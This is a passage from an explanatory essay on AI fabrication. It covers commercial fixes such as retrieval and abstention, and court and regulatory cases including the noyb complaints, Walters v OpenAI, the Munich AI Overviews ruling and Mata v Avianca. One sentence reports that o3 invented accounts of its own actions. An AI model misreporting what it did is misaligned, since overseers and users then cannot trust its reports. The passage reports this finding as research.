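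None of this makes the lossy-memory explanation wrong, since the evidence for it comes from other experiments. It doesn't make the missing-knowledge explanation wrong either. Pinecone's backers had a product to sell, but replacing the Facebook system's old index with a new one did let it give up-to-date answers.

### Cheap, quick and easy to sell

Retrieval may also have succeeded for reasons unrelated to what anyone thought about fabrication. The most important is probably that customers had little access to the models. When Pinecone raised its $100 million, OpenAI's customers could change the prompt, the temperature and the documents they supplied, but not GPT-4's weights, its post-training or the benchmarks that OpenAI used to choose between models. Even someone who was sure that post-training caused fabrication would have had to work with the prompt, the temperature and the documents.

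| Fix | Who can apply it | What a company can sell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower temperature | Anyone, if the model allows it | Almost nothing |
| Retrieval | Anyone with documents | Databases, search tools and consulting |
| Proof checking | Anyone whose subject has exact rules | A checker, or a model that comes with one |
| Rewards for abstention | Whoever can train the model | Usually only the finished model |
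| New scoring | Whoever runs the benchmarks | Very little |
| World models | Companies able to train new systems | A product, after years of research |

Retrieval is also faster and cheaper than retraining. A company that changes its refund rules can replace one document in the index the same afternoon, while retraining a model takes longer and might damage something else it had learned. Levine and colleagues gave essentially this reason for preferring a database to further training. It is a good reason to consider retrieval the more practical fix, but it doesn't show which cause is more likely.

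Cost alone doesn't explain where the money went. Changing the temperature setting is the cheapest fix, and developers could do it themselves in seconds, but no startup raised $100 million to offer it because there is hardly anything to sell.

If access to a model's weights matters more than belief in a particular explanation, companies that own the weights should choose different fixes from companies that don't. Roughly as this predicts, Meta and OpenAI trained their models to decline questions, while outside developers bought databases. But Meta and OpenAI also added web search, which they needed for recent events however they trained their models, so access can't be the whole reason for retrieval's popularity.

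Abstention is at a disadvantage as a product because buyers can't easily see its benefit. A buyer at a demonstration can see a retrieval system produce an answer with a link beside it. An assistant that says "I don't know" to half of the questions may be more honest, but it looks as if it isn't working. To notice the errors it avoided, the buyer would have to check a rival product's answers.

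## What have regulators and courts demanded, and which cause did they assume?

Courts and regulators have to apply existing laws, few of which mention language models. Privacy law treats a false statement about a person as inaccurate data, while libel law treats it as a publication. The choice of law therefore largely determines the remedy before anyone asks why the model made the statement up.

### Can a company correct what a model says about someone?

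In April 2024, the Vienna privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this wasn't possible. The company could block information when a prompt included the person's name, but only by blocking all information about them.

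noyb blamed next-word prediction, quoting OpenAI's own description of how ChatGPT works. But a right to correction suits a database, where somebody can find the wrong entry and change it, and a language model has no entry for a birthday. noyb came closer to a workable remedy when it objected that ChatGPT gave wrong dates instead of saying it didn't have the information. Its formal requests didn't include abstention, though. It asked the authority to investigate, make OpenAI disclose the data it held, bring its processing into line with the law and impose a fine.

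In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT blocked certain names, breaking off with an error message when it had to write one. One belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. The block stopped ChatGPT from repeating that claim, but also from saying that Hood had in fact reported the bribery.

A second complaint, noyb (2025), concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. ChatGPT invented the crimes but got his hometown and number of sons right. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model's data included those details or it got them right by chance.

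This time noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the output and "fine-tune" the model to give accurate results about Holmen. Fine-tuning is a remedy for a fault in the weights, although the complaint quotes OpenAI blaming the "probabilistic nature of machine learning". Fine-tuning a model on one person's details could also disturb what it has stored about people with similar names, as Kaplan and colleagues found with places. By the time noyb filed the complaint, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, and noyb accepted that the murder story might be less likely to appear.

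In May 2024, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, attributed ChatGPT's made-up outputs to its "probabilistic nature" and "the current training approach", as quoted in Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024). Those could be two causes with different fixes, and the taskforce didn't choose between them. It wanted OpenAI to tell users that answers may be made up, but found that such measures were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

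Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* adds that OpenAI was steering people toward erasure when correction wasn't technically feasible. Italy's authority had already accepted erasure as a fallback. In March 2023, it restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data, partly because of inaccurate answers, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about a month. Among its conditions for ChatGPT's return, the authority required OpenAI to let people have false information corrected, or erased if correction proved impossible.

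Neither of noyb's complaints has produced a decision. According to the procedural log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority attempted a settlement and then decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and the complaint had reached a complaint-handling unit in Ireland by January 2025. Ireland now leads on the Norwegian complaint too. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the first complaint as pending in October 2026, and noyb listed the second as pending in November.

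Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the case belonged to the Irish authority. The charges listed in ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) concern matters such as the legal basis for training, age checks and a data breach, but not inaccurate answers. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian case as Europe's only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind. It is therefore still unclear whether European law requires a developer to correct a model, or what would count as a correction.

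### Do warnings excuse the company?

In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters, who had no part in the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

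OpenAI relied on its warnings from early on, but a judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 (Ballard Spahr, 2024). In May 2025, with evidence about what Riehl had read and believed, the same court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Goldman (2025) quotes the order at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. The court gave three separate reasons for its ruling, and the warnings matter to two of them.

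The first reason was that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as stating "actual facts". Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's information. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The second reason was that Walters hadn't shown OpenAI was at fault. As a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The court counted the warnings and OpenAI's work to reduce errors as evidence against actual malice. The third reason was that Walters had conceded he suffered no actual damages.

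Goldman points out that if warnings are enough to defeat a defamation claim, nobody can win one against a chatbot's maker. The order is narrower, since it depends heavily on what Riehl knew. Some users trust ChatGPT's answers without checking them, and would have understood a false accusation differently than Riehl did. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, also doubts that warnings will keep their weight as people come to trust AI more. In England, Walters would probably have failed anyway, because a claimant there must show serious harm to reputation, and the one person who read the story didn't believe it.

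The court didn't need to explain why language models make things up to decide the case. It did treat errors as something a careful developer can reduce but not eliminate. This is close to Stone's inadvertent cause, except that OpenAI had foreseen the consequences.

### When are the words the company's own?

A German court was much stricter a year later. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making false claims about two related publishing companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam". The overview then stated that there was evidence of fraud, listed typical tricks, and advised readers on what to do. Its first source, a law firm's warning about another business, didn't mention the publishers.

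Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does. German law normally protects search engines from liability until somebody notifies them of an obvious violation. The court replied that the overview was Google's own statement because its structure and wording were new and, above all, because it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court added that people didn't need AI summaries to use the internet, since they could already use ordinary links.

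At the hearing, Google also argued that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can follow the links. The court was not persuaded, because the overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. German courts already apply the same rule to newspaper headlines, holding a publisher liable for a false impression even if the article inside would have corrected it. The court added that a summary everyone had to verify would be much less useful than Google said it was.

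The case differs from *Walters* partly because the publishers sought an order to stop the statements, not damages. Such an order doesn't require fault, and the publishers didn't have to prove a financial loss. Under the German rule, it was enough that Google had caused the false statement, and the court attributed the statement to Google because only Google could influence the algorithms. It didn't matter whether the system had stored facts poorly or misinterpreted its sources.

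By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. Google attributed the change to an update through machine learning. The court still ordered Google to stop making the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the judges thought that a "black box" might produce the same claims again. That is a reasonable concern about a language model, but it makes compliance hard to prove, because no number of correct answers rules out another false one.

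The ruling may be narrower than the headlines suggested. The publishers had complained and Google had done nothing effective, so the court left open the possibility that Google has to check an overview only after somebody complains. Google said in June that the decision wasn't final and that it was reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

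Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case. A maker of branded perfumes had objected to overviews that pointed users toward cheaper imitations. According to SKW Schwarz, the judges stressed that the text stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them. The two courts applied different laws, but their rulings together give search companies a reason to keep summaries faithful to their sources, though a faithful summary can still be false if its source is wrong.

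Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, places the Munich decision alongside three others from Germany. A Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied the law on personal reputation to a chatbot's fabrication. The higher court in Hamm held a cosmetic medicine company responsible for its website's chatbot, which had misrepresented its doctors, although the company argued that the chatbot was a third party. The company can still appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the Hamm case with a Canadian one from 2024, in which Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued in effect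 that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

### Did somebody intend it?

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, has sued Google, alleging that its chatbots, including Gemini's predecessor Bard, falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. A Delaware judge let the case proceed on 24 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

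Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot itself. Almost no one else who has explained fabrication alleges intent. The judge called the theory sensational but would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence, because an AI tool might be able to "review and understand its own programming". Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, is interested in the theory because it might help prove actual malice, the hardest part of such a case.

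The chatbot's confession is very poor evidence. A model usually has no access to the records of its own training, and when a user asks why it said something, it generates a plausible answer as it would for any other question. Transluce found that o3 invented accounts of its own actions. Google's internal documents would be much better evidence, and Starbuck may now see some of them. Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta won't help answer the question, because he dropped it after a settlement.

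### Why the lawyer has to check

The best-known example of fabricated citations in court is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and cited six cases that didn't exist. He testified that he had taken ChatGPT for a kind of search engine, and that it had not occurred to him that it could invent a case. He had also asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the reply that they were in the main legal databases. Schwartz held the lookup theory, as many other users do, and relied on it both to find the cases and to check them.

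In June 2023, the New York judge P. Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Much of the decision concerned how the lawyers kept defending the cited cases after the other side couldn't find them.

Lawyers' duty to check is much older than ChatGPT and doesn't depend on any explanation of why models err. Some judges still added new rules. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, announced in May 2023 that lawyers must certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output against print reporters or traditional legal databases. The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered a similar rule but decided against it in 2024. That year, the American Bar Association advised that how much a lawyer must check depends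 on the tool and the task.

Penalties have grown because small fines didn't stop lawyers from citing invented cases. In 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reasoning that if fines and embarrassment worked, there wouldn't be so many earlier cases like this one. England's High Court said that months of guidance had not been enough, and warned that lawyers who cite invented cases could face contempt proceedings. In one of the cases before it, 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that didn't exist.

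Retrieval tools haven't removed the need to check citations. In a California insurance case in 2025, lawyers who had used CoCounsel, Westlaw's research tools and Google Gemini filed a brief in which about nine of 27 citations were wrong. They and their firms had to pay about $31,000. The published decision doesn't establish which tool made which error. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for an American campaign group who submitted fake cases and, even after a warning, filed a corrected brief with more of them.

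Putting this duty on lawyers makes sense, since they can look up a case in minutes and the developer can't review every brief. But the courts sanctioned the people who filed the errors, so the rulings gave developers no direct reason to change their models. The rules also work best against invented cases because, as Magesh and colleagues pointed out, a real case that the tool has misdescribed takes much longer to catch.

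### Testing before release

In July 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information, which the Washington Post published. The FTC asked about complaints of false or disparaging statements, steps to reduce such statements, and how well consumers understood the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. It also asked how OpenAI chose its training data, refined its models and assessed risks before release. These questions covered several possible causes, and the FTC didn't commit itself to one. The inquiry doesn't appear to have led to public charges about fabrication.

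The standards agency NIST did name a cause. In its July 2024 generative AI profile, it attributed confabulation to the design of generative models, which imitate the statistical distribution of their training data. This combines the faulty-design explanation with Kalai and Vempala's argument about pretraining. In the profile, which is voluntary, NIST recommends measures such as checking sources and citations before and after release, and not judging a system from a few anecdotes. It doesn't tell developers to build a different kind of system.

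The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but only from systems that it classes as high-risk. Their instructions must state that level and how the developer measured it. Research tools for judges are on the high-risk list, but tools for lawyers in private practice and general chatbots generally aren't. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in most cases until as late as December 2027. The Munich publishers couldn't use the Act against Google because the court held that it lets people complain to a supervisory authority but gives them no claim of their own.

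A duty to report accuracy could encourage more guessing, depending on how accuracy is measured. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested removed many errors but lowered accuracy, so if the law required only an accuracy figure, the more reliable version of a model would look worse. The Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, so Europe could ask for errors and abstentions to be reported separately. No authority appears to have adopted a scoring rule that credits abstention.

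Texas has come closest to regulating a hallucination score. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' records for hospitals, advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general said the figure was probably inaccurate, and in September 2024 the company agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such figures or to have an independent auditor check them. It didn't admit wrongdoing or pay a fine. The settlement leaves companies free to choose their own measure, but customers can find out whether an abstention counts as an error.

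### Who pays for the damage?

Compensation has been rare, and *Walters* was a bad test because the plaintiff had lost nothing. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a better case. It sued Google after an AI Overview falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing the company, which says customers canceled contracts as a result. Lambert reports in *Defamation in the AI Age* that in July 2025 the company was asking a federal court to send the case back to the state court where it began.

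Others are suing over physical harm. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor says inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. A warning may help OpenAI less in this case than it did in *Walters*, because the pastor says he relied on ChatGPT's advice, while Riehl had disbelieved the answer he got.

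A new EU product liability directive covers software, and member states must apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product will not have to prove that its maker was careless. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not damage to reputation, so it wouldn't help Holmen unless he could show medically recognized psychological harm. Under the directive, information is not a product, so courts will have to decide whether a false answer about a drug dose is information or a defect in the software that wrote it.

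### Which demands can a developer meet?

| Demand | Example | What it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the record | noyb's complaints | A record that somebody can edit, such as a search index |
| Warn the user | The EU taskforce | Very little, but the model makes things up as often as before |
| Verify the output | *Mata*, Munich | A reliable source to compare it with |
| Test before release | NIST, the AI Act | A scoring rule that separates errors from abstentions |
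| Compensate the injured | Wolf River Electric | Proof of harm and, in many cases, fault |

Of the demands made by regulators and courts, the demand to correct false data is the one whose feasibility depends most on the cause of the error. If a model gives a false birthday because it lacks the knowledge, a developer can supply the right date through retrieval. If the cause is lossy memory, retrieval still helps, but changing the weights may make the model less accurate about something else. Lowering the temperature would not help when the model's most likely answer is false, and if the date varies between attempts, there is no single error to correct. A developer who blames post-training or test scoring would teach the model to decline questions about private people. That would protect many people at once, although the legal requirement is to correct one person's data.

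The Munich court thought that Google could verify an overview by comparing it with the linked pages. This is technically feasible, but deleting every answer that fails the check could remove many correct ones. The Decoder reports an analysis by the startup Oumi, in which 91 percent of AI Overviews were correct but the linked sources didn't support 56 percent of the correct ones. At those rates, the correct answers deleted would make up about half of all answers. Checking only accusations against named people and companies, where the legal risk lies, would remove far fewer correct answers.

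Courts can award compensation without knowing why a model made something up, but damages could still act on the cause that Kalai and colleagues emphasize. They would work like the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose and most benchmarks leave out. Suppose a correct answer about someone is worth one cent to a company and a false one costs it an average of 99 cents in damages. The company should then want its model to answer only when the model's confidence is above 99 percent. For now the average cost of a false answer is probably tiny, because few people ever see the false answers about them and fewer sue.

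### Is it a defense that errors are unavoidable?

In *Walters*, the plaintiff argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make things up. The judge rejected this argument because it would make anyone who operated a language model liable for every mistake, however careful they were. That reasoning doesn't require a proof that fabrication is inevitable, only that care reduces it without ending it. None of these cases seems to have depended on the inevitability theorems, which show that a model must fail on some question but don't explain why it accused a particular person of embezzlement.

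Google made a related argument in Munich, claiming that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but the court said Google hadn't substantiated this. The EU taskforce of data protection authorities said that companies can't use technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR, although Italy's authority had accepted erasure where correction was impossible.

noyb turned the same premise into a case for restriction. One of its lawyers, Maartje de Graaf, argued in 2024 that a system unable to produce accurate results should not generate data about individuals. Taken literally, this would prevent a chatbot from answering most questions about living people, including those it gets right. Italy's restriction in 2023 went some way in that direction, but inaccuracy was only one of several grounds for it, and the service returned while still making errors.

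OpenAI has since made the defense harder to use. In 2024, it told noyb's complainant that factual accuracy was still "an area of active research". In September 2025, four months after winning against Walters, it wrote that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain, and published figures in which one model made about a third as many errors as another. Walters lost on negligence partly because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and a future plaintiff could offer those figures as such evidence.
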